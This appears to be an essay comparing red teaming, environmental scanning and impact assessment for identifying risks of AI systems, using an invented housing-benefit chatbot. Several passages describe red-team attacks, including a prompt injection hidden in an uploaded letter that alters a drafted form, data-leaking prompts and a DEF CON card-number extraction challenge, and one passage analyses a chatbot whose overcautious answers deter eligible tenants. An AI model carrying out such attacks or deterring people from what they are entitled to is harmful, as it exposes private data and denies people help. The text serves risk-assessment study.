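# Red teaming, environmental scans and impact assessments as ways of identifying the risks of a new AI system

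## The three methods and what a complete list of risks would be

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually wants to know how the system could hurt someone. In red teaming, it attacks the system to see what goes wrong. In an environmental scan, it surveys what other people already know about similar systems and the world in which they are used. In an impact assessment, it works through the system's uses and the people they affect, generally with a questionnaire. Each method produces a list of risks, and a developer with limited time has reason to ask which list is the most complete. This question is hardest to answer for red teaming and impact assessment. No published trial appears to have run both on the same AI system and compared the lists, so an answer has to rely on partial and indirect evidence. The value of that evidence depends on what counts as a risk and what makes a list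 of risks complete.

### Risk, hazard and harm

The usual vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Risk management* (2022), a short dictionary of risk terms, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. The dictionary is for organisations and the risks they face, so what counts as a risk depends heavily on whose objectives are considered. If only the maker's objectives are considered, a chatbot that misleads its users without harming its maker might barely count as a risk.

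Safety engineers use a narrower definition of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. If a letting agency gives a chatbot access to its tenants' files, that access is a hazard. If the chatbot shows one tenant's bank details to another and the account is then emptied, the disclosure is a hazardous event and the loss of the money is the harm.

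The safety definition of risk suits AI systems better than the organisational one, provided that "harm" covers more than the injuries and property damage that concern engineers of helmets and floor coverings. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, includes infringements of human rights, harms to equality and harms to society at large among the harms of AI systems. A screening program that wrongly refuses someone a flat causes no injury or property damage, but any useful list of the program's risks would include wrongful refusals.

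ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the same dictionary, defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". This includes identifying the sources of a risk, the events that could set it off, their causes and their possible consequences. ISO's note on the term lists historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and the needs of interested parties as possible inputs. That list describes environmental scans and impact assessments rather well. It doesn't include attacking the finished product, though the definition doesn't rule that out.

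Risk identification is an early step in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the order that most standards share. An organisation first plans, deciding what the system is for and how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies risks, analyses how likely and serious each one is, evaluates whether each is acceptable, and mitigates those that are not. These steps can repeat and overlap. ISO's general guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), describe the process as iterative in practice, and ISO/IEC's safety guide treats hazard identification as part of analysis.

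The order matters because a risk that nobody identifies won't be analysed or mitigated, at least until it comes to light some other way. In ISO/IEC usage, even "safe" means only protected from *recognised* hazards, though the public may understand the word differently.

Risk identification produces a risk inventory, which practitioners often call a risk register. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the inventory also document the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods, and the changes from one version to the next. Without this information, a later reader cannot tell whether the searchers ruled out a missing risk or never looked for it.

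### Where the methods come from

Red teaming takes its name from military exercises in which a "red" force plays the enemy. Computer security adopted the practice, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats emulating an adversary as its defining feature. AI developers use the term more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, acknowledges in *What is Red Teaming?* that the term has no clear definition in AI. It defines red teaming roughly as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. In one of its examples, from Google DeepMind, one language model wrote test questions for another, and about 500,000 of them drew offensive replies. In another, from Anthropic, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing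 whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

Red teaming means searching for a system's failures by interacting with it as an adversary or a deliberately difficult user would. It can be targeted, where the team tests for risks named in advance, as Anthropic's experts did, or open-ended, where the team has no fixed list and hopes to find risks that nobody had thought of.

The "environment" in environmental scanning means a company's surroundings, including ecology only when it affects the company. Francis Aguilar, a Harvard business professor, introduced the practice in *Scanning the business environment* (1967), in which managers gather information about events outside the firm to steer its future course. Harris and Brooker (2025) trace its later development in *Environmental Scanning*. Aguilar had sorted outside influences into economic, technical, political and social ones.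 Arnold Brown of the Institute for Life Insurance rearranged the four headings, and a later variant, PEST analysis, became much better known than scanning itself. Executives often complete a PEST analysis in a few hours or days. Writers after Aguilar also widened scanning to include trends inside the organisation, and other fields, including health and education, have increasingly adopted it in recent years. Practitioners particularly value "weak signals", which are small early signs of something that may become important.

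Harris and Brooker acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for environmental scanning. People also confuse it with related methods, especially horizon scanning, which comes from futures studies and aims to forecast, whereas an environmental scan also covers the present. For an AI system, a useful definition is a systematic survey of outside information (research, incidents, laws, markets, expert opinion) for risks that bear on that system. The developer of a tool that transcribes medical consultations might learn from a scan that doctors had caught a competitor's tool inventing drug names. The developer could then list that risk without testing the new tool.

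In all its versions, an impact assessment is a structured process, usually built on a questionnaire, for working out how a proposed system could affect people and society. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that impact assessment has a long history in environmental studies, finance, cybersecurity and data protection. Human-rights practice has its own version, which outside assessors often carry out. The institute distinguishes an impact assessment, which looks at both good and bad effects, from a risk assessment, which looks at how likely the harmful ones are. It also reports that the field has no common vocabulary, that writers use "risk", "impact" and "harm" interchangeably, and that some bodies call their methods "frameworks" or "toolkits".

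Most impact assessments go on to rank the risks, plan mitigations, arrange monitoring and communicate the results. Red teams often pass their findings on for measurement and repair. A method may be worth using for these later steps even if it finds few risks, but completeness concerns only the risks each method identifies.

### Models and systems, classes and instances

Two lists of risks may differ because one covers a model and the other covers a system. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the product that people use, which Sinha and colleagues describe as typically one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Those layers can add risks, because parts that are secure on their own may be vulnerable when combined. They can also remove risks, because engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls.

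Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, its first product to use OpenAI's GPT-4, shows the difference in practice. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 specialists first probed the model alone in an open-ended way, looking for as many risks and failures as they could find. More than 50 then tested the chat application with its safeguards in place. The second round was more targeted because the team already had a list of risks from the first, but the team still found new ones. The Forum is an industry group. Its account doesn't give the number of new risks, so it can't show how incomplete the model's list was. Still, the account suggests that a developer who buys a model with a list of its risks needs to look for more.

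Entries on a list also vary widely in how general they are. A risk class is a general kind of risk, such as privacy loss or fraud. A failure instance is one concrete way a particular system goes wrong, such as a prompt that makes it reveal personal data. Computer security catalogues the two separately. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of flaw, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists specific flaws in specific products. Sinha and colleagues propose a similar split for AI vulnerabilities that nobody knows how to fix, in which the general attack would count as a class and each working version of it as a separate vulnerability.

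Suppose a bank's customer-service chatbot has exactly five classes of risk: privacy loss, fraud, bad financial advice, worse service for customers with poor English, and customers trusting it too much. Suppose it also has 200 failure instances, 160 of which are prompts that make it leak another customer's data. Assessors with a good questionnaire list all five classes but no instances. A red team lists only the 160 leaking prompts, which are 80 per cent of the instances but belong to a single class. An engineer could start repairs right away from the red team's list, but she wouldn't learn from it that fraud was a problem. She would find fraud on the assessors' list, but no specific failures to start repairing.

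Real exercises are seldom so lopsided. A questionnaire can prompt someone to describe a specific failure, and a red team can sort its prompts into classes. Still, which list is more complete for this chatbot depends on whether one counts specific failures or classes.

### Why nobody can read completeness off a list

The completeness of an inventory is the share of a system's real risks that it contains. If *R* is the set of real risks and *L* the set of entries on the list, then

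completeness = |*L* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|,

that is, the number of real risks on the list divided by the number of real risks there are. Anyone can count *L*. Nobody knows *R*, and if the developer did know it there would be no need to search.

The length of a list is a poor guide to its completeness, because a long list may contain duplicates and risks that are not real. The denominator, the total number of risks, also depends on how finely the risks are divided. Two prompts that differ by a comma could count as one instance or two, and privacy loss could count as one class or half a dozen. A percentage is therefore meaningful only once the people counting have agreed on how to split and merge risks. Even then, a list could contain 95 per cent of a system's risks and lack the one that kills people, because the formula gives every risk the same weight.

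A well-organised list of risks can mislead. Many assessors start from taxonomies, which are ready-made classifications of AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Koessler and Schuett (2023), note that taxonomies help to reduce blind spots but may give a false sense of completeness where empirical data are lacking. Red teams can also miss risks. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields such as chemistry, law and education, and chose the fields partly by the risks that people had already observed in language models. The Frontier Model Forum says the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. It could hardly have been, because the choice of experts largely determined what they would notice. ISO sensibly asks those who identify risks to consider the limits of their knowledge and their own biases, but doing so does not reveal which risks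 they have missed.

Researchers therefore estimate completeness with substitutes, and each substitute has its own way of going wrong.

One way to judge whether a list of risks is complete is to compare the lists that different methods or teams produce. If two groups search independently, the more their lists overlap, the fewer risks probably remain unfound, and statisticians can use the overlap to estimate how many both groups missed. This inference depends heavily on independence, since two teams of engineers from one company may agree because they share the same blind spots. Low overlap can also mislead, because a list of classes of risk and a list of prompts might share almost no entries even where they concern the same dangers.

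Researchers can also compare a method's findings with a list of risks drawn up by experts, either for the system in question or for AI in general. Ziosi and colleagues mention several general lists, including the AI Risk Repository. The comparison yields an actual percentage, but only of the risks the experts already know, so a red team gets no credit for discovering a new one. Assessors who worked from the same list will score well whether or not they understood the system.

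Researchers can check a list of risks against later incidents by using incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Many of the reports are voluntary, however, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that the cases which reach a database may be the ones that drew public attention, not the likeliest or the worst. Past incidents also provide little information about kinds of failure that have yet to occur. When a developer identifies a risk and fixes it, no incident follows, so the most useful entry on a list can look like a false alarm. Chronic harm, which builds up over repeated or widespread use and is not visible in any single output, seldom takes the form of an event that someone could report.

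These substitutes favour different methods. General reference lists consist mostly of classes of risk, which suits impact assessment. Incident reports tend to describe particular failures of particular products, which is closer to what a red team records. For the same system and the same two lists of findings, impact assessment could well score higher against a reference list and red teaming against incident reports.

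## How each method finds risks and which risks it misses

To compare the methods, suppose a city council plans to put a chatbot on its website to help tenants apply for housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of people on low incomes. The council buys a language model from a supplier and connects it to its guidance pages and case records. Tenants can ask the chatbot about the rules, check the progress of a claim, and have it draft the application form from their answers and uploaded documents. A council officer still decides every claim.

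### Red teaming the chatbot

A red team usually begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and to whom. For the council, the threats might include a swindler who wants claimants' bank details and a tenant who misreads the question about savings and gets a confident wrong answer. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities, because they have already seen early test results. Outside testers then narrow or widen the search. The staff's guesses about where the danger lies therefore shape the list of risks from the start.

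Organisers choose testers to suit the threat model. For its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI put less weight on scientific expertise than it had for GPT-4, and more on experience with misleading pictures and with bias in how images show people. The council might recruit two security testers, a welfare adviser, a housing officer and speakers of the languages its tenants use. Without the welfare adviser, the other testers could easily fail to recognise a false statement about the benefit rules. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, since testers need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models.

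The council must also decide which version of the chatbot to give the testers. A model without safeguards suits an open-ended search because testers can see what it is capable of, but some of their findings will be out of date once engineers add the safeguards. The finished product is closer to what tenants will use, but if testers get it only after release, tenants may find the failures first. The supplier's bare model has no connection to the case records, so testers who had only that model would miss the risk of the chatbot disclosing a record.

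Testers then probe the system by hand, with automated tools, or both. If a tester types a guessed reference number and the chatbot tells her about a stranger's claim, a colleague can write a script that tries 5,000 more numbers and counts how many expose a claim. Red teams also use language models to write hostile prompts, and sometimes use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to grade the replies. Automation is good at finding more cases of a known failure, but the first case is often found by a person trying something odd.

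Each tester records the prompt, the reply, the kind of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for it. The developer then checks the findings against its policies on what the system may do. If no policy covers a finding, someone has to decide whether to write one. A careless developer could lose the most original findings at this step, because existing policies are less likely to cover a new kind of failure.

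The last step is retesting. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 uncovered gaps in the safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and turned some of the prompts into automatic tests that it could easily rerun. The council would need similar tests, since its supplier may update the model without much warning. These tests can show that an old failure has come back, but they are much less likely to find a new kind.

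### Scanning the chatbot's surroundings

Harris and Brooker found no agreed procedure for environmental scanning, so the steps here are reasonable practice, not a standard. The council first sets the scope. It may find very little if it searches only for housing-benefit chatbots, and it will find more than it can read if it searches for AI in general. A workable scope might cover chatbots in public services, the housing-benefit rules, the supplier, and frauds against claimants, over the past five years and the next two.

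Different sources reveal different risks. Research papers describe known weaknesses of language models, and incident databases record failures of similar products. Bills before parliament can reveal that a rule will soon change. The supplier's notices may include the model's retirement date. Interviews can uncover things nobody has published, such as a neighbouring council's decision to abandon its own chatbot after a trial.

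*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives some of the most practical advice on identifying risks from this material. Koessler and Schuett chose ten techniques from more than 100 used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. The ten are meant for companies trying to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They focused mainly on catastrophes but say the techniques also work for other risks. Two of the ten suit a scan well.

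A taxonomy can do more than remind people of known risks. Koessler and Schuett discuss a classification of global catastrophes that sorts them by the system that fails and by how the failure spreads. The only AI risk it mentions is weaponisation. Koessler and Schuett combine its categories differently and find another AI risk, that the food supply could collapse because people had come to depend on AI systems and trusted them too much. The council could draw a grid with kinds of harm down the side and groups of people across the top. The box for "loses money" and "never uses the chatbot" looks empty at first, but someone trying to fill it might remember that the council plans to cut its telephone desk.

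The other is scenario analysis, in which people combine a few uncertain trends and ask what could go wrong under each combination. The council might consider whether parliament changes the benefit rules and whether the supplier retires the model, which gives four scenarios. In the worst, both happen in the same month, and an untested model starts explaining rules that aren't yet in the guidance. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true. This matters less for a list of risks than for a forecast, because a risk can be worth listing even if it never happens. The technique also doesn't include a way to choose the trends.

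The council then merges duplicates and filters the remaining items by asking whether the same thing could happen there. A report that a hospital's chatbot invented drug doses is relevant to housing benefit, because a language model can make up a plausible income limit in the same way. If an official discards the report because it mentions drugs, the council loses a real risk and nobody will notice. Keeping the rejected items, with the reasons for rejecting them, is a simple safeguard.

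### Assessing the chatbot's impact

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for automated decision systems. The version current in May 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. An open licence lets other organisations, such as the invented council, reuse the tool. Microsoft has its own form, which Koessler and Schuett list among the models that AI companies could follow when writing a checklist.

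Under the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials first say what needs the system will meet, whether they considered doing the job without automation, and what would happen if they did not deploy it. They also say whether the service reaches disadvantaged groups, whether the system would create barriers for disabled people, and whether fraudsters might target it.

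Officials then rate the possible harms on a scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They rate effects on rights and freedoms, on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment, and must explain each rating in writing. They also judge how long the effects could last and whether they are reversible. The impact questions have no separate scale for likelihood. The council could add one with a risk matrix, a grid that Koessler and Schuett recommend for ranking risks by consequence and probability.

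Some of the most productive questions officials consider are which groups would suffer most, what happens to people the system isn't applied to, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. An engineer thinking about the chatbot's answers might never think of these questions without help.

The tool also produces a score, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of how well officials searched for risks. The risk questions carry up to 169 points. If the project earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points available for mitigation, the score falls by 15 per cent. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts it in level III of four, "high impact". If it also earns 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it moves to level II, "moderate impact", although the list of risks has not changed. The World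 Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can create risk.

Consultation is meant to reveal risks that officials would miss on their own. The Canadian guidance requires them to consult lawyers and recommends consulting privacy and diversity specialists. The form also has entries for outside groups, including clients or their representatives. A tenants' association could tell the council things its own experts don't know, such as why some people already avoid the council's website.

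Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, then review it on a schedule and whenever its functions change. Repeating the assessment can change the list of risks. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that different impacts become apparent at different times, and that assessments made in advance rest on existing information such as earlier uses. The council's assessors would know at the design stage that the chatbot handles personal data, but they might learn only later that tenants tell it about their illnesses.

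### Three lists for one chatbot

The table gives three plausible entries from each method.

| Method | Risk on the list | Why this method reveals it | Where it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | A guessed reference number brings up a stranger's claim. | A tester can try it and see the reply. | Assessors may list privacy without suspecting this route. |
| Red teaming | An instruction hidden in an uploaded letter changes the rent on the draft form. | A tester can plant the letter and check the form. | A scan can turn up the general attack, but no outside report shows that it works here. |
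| Red teaming | The chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice. | Testers can ignore the official purpose, as tenants will. | Assessors start from the official purpose, which is benefit claims. |
| Environmental scan | Parliament changes the savings limit in April and the chatbot's guidance becomes wrong. | The bill is public. | On the day of a red-team test, the answer is still right. |
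| Environmental scan | Swindlers copy the chatbot to collect bank details. | Police and other councils have seen similar frauds. | The swindlers never touch the real system, so red teamers have nothing to attack. |
| Environmental scan | The supplier retires the model halfway through the year. | The supplier has announced a date. | Red teamers and assessors both examine the present version. |
| Impact assessment | Cautious answers put off tenants who qualify, and they never apply. | Assessors have to consider people whom the system overlooks. | Each answer looks reasonable to a tester, and nobody reports an incident. |
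| Impact assessment | People who cannot use the chatbot wait longer after the council cuts its telephone desk. | Assessors consider staffing and people outside the system. | Testers see only the chatbot. |
| Impact assessment | Tenants hide facts about their health because they don't know who will read them. | Assessors trace the data and consult tenants' groups. | Testers type invented details and have nothing to fear. |

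The example shows how the three methods could produce reasonable lists of risks for the same chatbot with little overlap. Because it is invented, it can't show that any method finds more risks than another. In practice the lists would overlap more. A security-minded assessor might think of the guessed reference number, and a red team that included a welfare adviser might notice the discouraging answers. Some risks would also appear on all three lists in different forms. For example, the red team could record wrong advice about eligibility as a failed prompt, the scanners as a problem another council had, and the assessors as a heading in their assessment.

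The borrowed form could also miss the risk that a tenant reads a discouraging answer and gives up. Its Canadian wording includes housing benefits as an example of social assistance, but under type of automation, officials can say only that the system makes an administrative decision or that it supports an officer in making one. This chatbot mainly supports the applicant. The later questions about whether "the decision" is reversible naturally direct attention to the officer's ruling, although the tenant's decision to give up could do the most damage. An assessor who reads the question about overlooked people broadly would catch this risk, but one who reads it literally might not.

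### Limits of red teaming

Red teaming usually needs a working system to test. By the time the council has a working chatbot, it has signed a contract and perhaps warned the telephone staff about their jobs, so a finding that the whole plan is unwise comes late. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI developers have narrowed a broad exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in models. It proposes red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how the project might affect different groups, and what new problems it might create.

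The council should ask those questions, but they are very close to the ones in an impact assessment. If red teaming means interacting with a system, a meeting about a chatbot that does not yet exist isn't red teaming, even if the people in it think like attackers. The proposal therefore gives more support for looking for risks early than for the claim that attacking systems can reveal them at that stage. A prototype would partly solve this problem. Before signing a contract, the council could connect the supplier's model to made-up case records and have testers attack it.

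Chronic harm is harder to find through testing. Suppose 10,000 tenants who qualify for benefit use the chatbot in a year, and its cautious phrasing puts off 2 per cent of them, who would have applied after speaking to a person. Those 200 households go without money they were entitled to. A tester who reads one of the 200 conversations sees a sentence such as "you may not qualify, but you can still apply", which is accurate and polite. Automated testing helps a little, since a script could simulate thousands of tenants and show that the chatbot discourages some groups more than others, but it cannot show whether a real tenant closes the page and gives up.

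Red teams also often fail to find out what people could do without the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a paper arguing for a change in how researchers test AI, complain that red-team exercises stop once harmful content appears and that their reports rarely include such a baseline. They propose to measure what they call uplift:

*U* = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it.

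Suppose a red team finds that the council's chatbot will coach someone to write a false benefit claim. That finding doesn't show how much the chatbot adds to the danger. To measure this, the council could ask 50 volunteers to write a false claim with the chatbot and 50 to write one without it, using ordinary tools such as web search. If 10 succeed without the chatbot and 11 with it, *U* (the ratio of the two success rates) is 1.1, and the chatbot adds very little to the danger. If 40 succeed with it instead of 11, *U* is 4 and the council has a serious problem.

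A baseline can show that an entry doesn't belong among the system's real risks, but it can't uncover new ones. Baselines can also be expensive, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that experiments with dangerous tasks raise ethical problems, so researchers have to use safer substitutes. Baselines are less useful for many ordinary failures, such as a chatbot showing one tenant another's claim, because these are clearly wrong without a control group for comparison.

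### Limits of scans

Environmental scans mostly find risks that someone has already noticed. If no public body has yet connected a chatbot to its case records, there will be no reports of what happens when one does. People doing a scan also tend to use other people's risk categories. A taxonomy designed for global catastrophes will have no category for the risk that a tenant hides her illness from a housing office.

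Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies but say that a fully comprehensive one is rarely possible, so they advise companies to keep at least two that complement each other and to review them regularly. An official who has written something under every heading of a single taxonomy can reasonably feel finished, especially if the headings are neat. A second taxonomy can reveal a gap by including a heading that the first one lacked. If people with similar concerns wrote both, however, the second may have the same gap.

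Interviews and scenarios are the better response to the criticism that scans only look backwards, because people can describe worries about things that have not happened yet. But the results depend heavily on whom the council interviews and which trends it chooses. A scan can still miss a failure caused by how this chatbot's parts work together, because nobody outside the council has used that combination.

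### Limits of impact assessments

The risks an assessor lists depend on the form, the official description of the system's purpose, and her willingness to record bad news. On the Canadian form, questions about data carry up to 55 of the 169 risk points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact, which may lead busy officials to focus on databases when they should be thinking about tenants. Officials must also explain how they will confine the system to the needs they have identified. This is sensible, but tenants with an eviction notice will ask the chatbot about it even if eviction advice is not one of those needs.

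The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the project gets no credit for safeguards that nobody can confirm. But when the question is about risk, an official who has no idea whether fraudsters would target the chatbot picks the answer that makes it look safer. Some questions have an "unsure" option with space for an explanation, which is a better way to keep an uncertain risk on the list.

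Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raise a deeper objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They argue that the "impacts" in an assessment are only stand-ins for harms. Environmental assessors estimate the level of pollutants in a river, although people care about whether their children fall ill. The council might similarly measure access to benefit by the share of tenants who finish their conversation with the chatbot. That share would include a tenant who receives a wrong answer, thanks the chatbot and leaves.

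Their most troubling example is a 2018 human-rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, on which the company worked with a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants organised it around internationally recognised rights. Under the right to security, they noted that Facebook might fail to identify or remove accounts used to spread hatred or incite violence. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, they did not mention the refugee crisis in which some 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, and to which critics accused Facebook of contributing. The consultants identified the correct class of risk but left out the harm that had prompted the assessment, even though it had already happened and should have been easy to see. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to assume that assessors have understood a risk because they have filled in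 the heading for it.

Metcalf and colleagues also warn that assessors who assume their work is comprehensive can obscure other kinds of harm. In environmental protection, risk assessments helped set permissible levels of lead exposure, and researchers later found that some of those levels damaged children's thinking and behaviour. A limit set too high fails to warn people of harm and gives them a reason to stop looking for it.

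They propose keeping the stand-ins as close to the harms as possible, which makes it harder to overlook the harm behind a number. This requires several kinds of expertise. With pollution, a chemist can follow the toxin through groundwater, a doctor can explain what it does to the body, and a psychologist can explain how it affects children's learning. For the council, a welfare adviser could trace a wrong answer to a missed claim, then to rent arrears, and perhaps to an eviction.

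An impact assessment also depends on the candour of the person who fills in the form, who often runs the project and wants it to go ahead. Metcalf and colleagues point out that organisations that judge their own assessments can gradually come to define what counts as an impact. They also report that Canadian critics think scored yes-or-no questions make for shallow accountability. The form's newer wording partly addresses this by requiring officials to explain many of their ratings. Canadian departments must also publish their final results, so a tenants' group could challenge what it reads, but it would have more trouble challenging the omission of a risk that the official knew about.

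### The dispute over unknown risks

In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, held an online workshop to advise the British government on finding risks in large AI models. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises the discussion among participants from universities, companies, charities, the law and government. They thought red teaming was useful for known risks and medium-term risks, but limited for identifying unknown or chronic risks.

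A policy brief from the same year seems to contradict them. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red teaming can identify unexpected failures, or "unknown unknowns", if it is part of a broad process open to outsiders. The evidence on both sides is thin. The workshop collected opinions, while the brief draws on interviews, earlier research and observation of a large public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference. According to the brief, that exercise could not have found unknown unknowns because the organisers had fixed 21 challenges in advance.

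The distinction between risk classes and failure instances resolves some of the disagreement. At DEF CON, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and over 1,000 of the more than 2,000 submissions showed a model doing so. The attackers found many unknown instances, since nobody knew beforehand which conversations would work. They found no new class, because leaking private data was on the list before the event. If the workshop participants meant new classes, and Friedler and colleagues meant surprising instances, both could be right.

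OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, fit this explanation less neatly. Testers found that the model sometimes began imitating the user's voice, which no one had intended. Ahmad and colleagues present this as the discovery of a novel risk. Whether it is a new class of risk depends on how finely one divides the classes. A developer could already have listed voice impersonation with a fraudster in mind, and could count the finding as another instance of it. But a model that imitates its user unprompted is different enough from a fraudster's tool that someone could reasonably list it separately. Either way, the finding counts against any claim that red teams only confirm what people expect. Because it is one example chosen by the company that ran the tests, it shows that such discoveries happen but not how often.

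People also mean different things by "unknown". Much of the case for broad participation is that outsiders notice what the builders overlook. If a welfare adviser spots that the council's chatbot gets joint tenancies wrong, she has found a risk that was unknown to the council, though every adviser in the city could have named it. The workshop participants also wanted varied perspectives on red teams, so the two sources agree on this point. But red teaming has no special advantage in finding risks that somebody already knows, since the council could also have learned about joint tenancies by interviewing the adviser for a scan or consulting her during an assessment.

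Red teaming seems to have an advantage in finding risks that nobody has thought of, because a system can surprise the person using it, whereas assessors can only write down what occurs to them. Koessler and Schuett say that checklists, including impact assessments, tend to miss unknown unknowns. More open questions help, but they require more expertise from the people answering. Red teaming largely loses its advantage if the team works from a fixed list, and it can only reveal surprises that appear during testing.

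The distinction between classes and instances is little help with chronic harms. "Eligible tenants miss out on benefit" is a familiar class, but the council's red team could search every transcript without finding an instance, because the harm depends on what tenants do afterwards and how many of them do it. Red teamers also have to decide what counts as a failure. According to Friedler and colleagues, red teaming works best where everyone can agree that something is a flaw, as with a leaked card number, and worst where the outcome is complex or contested, as with fairness. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 200 discouraged households out of 10,000 is a fault in the chatbot or an acceptable side effect of careful wording. An assessor can identify that risk by thinking about who might give up, but the council would have to observe what tenants actually do to find out whether it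 is real.

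## Controlled studies of how people find risks in AI systems

An experiment could settle much of the dispute over what red teams and assessors can find. The city council could give its benefits chatbot to several red teams and the plans for it to several groups of assessors, and allow everyone the same number of hours. Judges who didn't know which method had produced which entry could then merge the results into one list. The share of that list each method found would show roughly how complete it was. A search of AI preprints found no study that ran both methods on the same AI system and compared the lists, though the search may have missed one.

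Researchers have instead run experiments that compare versions of the same method. Some gave people different assessment forms, or tools that suggest risks. Others varied a red team's members or instructions.

### Three assessment forms in one classroom

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested three existing impact assessment forms on 38 students taking a course on the social and ethical implications of AI. The forms came from Microsoft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat and the US CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs. The students met over Zoom for one 80-minute class and worked in randomly chosen teams of three or four. Within each team, they played the roles of a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users.

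Each team assessed one of two imaginary products, both built on the same lifelike video chatbot. In one, users could describe whomever they wanted to talk to, and in the other, the chatbot held first interviews with job applicants. Before and after the exercise, each student named the three issues that the developers most needed to address, and chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness, safety or privacy.

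Half the students chose a different value the second time. The new issues they wrote down are more revealing, because they tended to match the form they had used. Five of the 14 students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping, and nobody who had used another form did. Several students who had used the US form worried about children, and it was the only form with a question about people under 18. No team had more than four members, so the five students who listed stereotyping came from at least two teams. One persuasive teammate therefore can't explain the pattern, though the sample is tiny.

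The forms also seem to have broadened what students considered. After the exercise, some named harms that no student had listed beforehand, including job losses and other effects on people who would never use the product. More students than before also suggested remedies, such as a way to check whether a recording was real.

Johnson and Heidari conclude that the students collectively reported a more comprehensive set of issues. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each student could name only three issues, so anyone who added stereotyping had to leave something else out. They also had no reference list of the products' risks to compare the answers with, and they analysed the questionnaires rather than the completed forms, which would have been closer to real risk inventories.

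Also, no group discussed the products without a form. Students might well have thought of job losses after talking for an hour about a chatbot that interviews people. Comparing the forms partly avoids this problem, because every team had a discussion but only some had the question about children. The evidence that a form's contents steer people is therefore stronger than the evidence that using a form is better than just talking.

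Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as suggestive. The students' average concern about generative AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 4.00 to 4.32. Among the 12 students who used the Canadian form, it rose by 0.08, a total of one point among them. The same students raised their rating of machine-learning experts' responsibility by 0.42, more than users of either of the other forms did. Johnson and Heidari suspect that the Canadian form's detailed questions about mitigation were the reason. These ratings measure attitudes, and someone can become more worried without thinking of a new risk.

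The students' complaints about the forms are also useful evidence. One said that the Canadian form had no question about accessibility or about which groups might suffer most, and the Treasury Board has since added questions on accessibility. Another thought that Microsoft's form barely went beyond privacy and non-discrimination. Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms didn't seem to apply, because the forms are written for assessors who know what the system is for. This is a much more serious problem for a company that sells a general-purpose model than for a council that wants to help tenants claim housing benefit.

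Practitioners might do better or worse than the students. A housing officer would know far more about her own service than the students could learn from a one-paragraph description of an invented product, and she could ask a lawyer about the legal terms that confused some of the students. But she would also have colleagues who wanted the project to go ahead, which could make her reluctant to list risks, while the students had nothing to lose by listing them.

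### Tools that suggest risks

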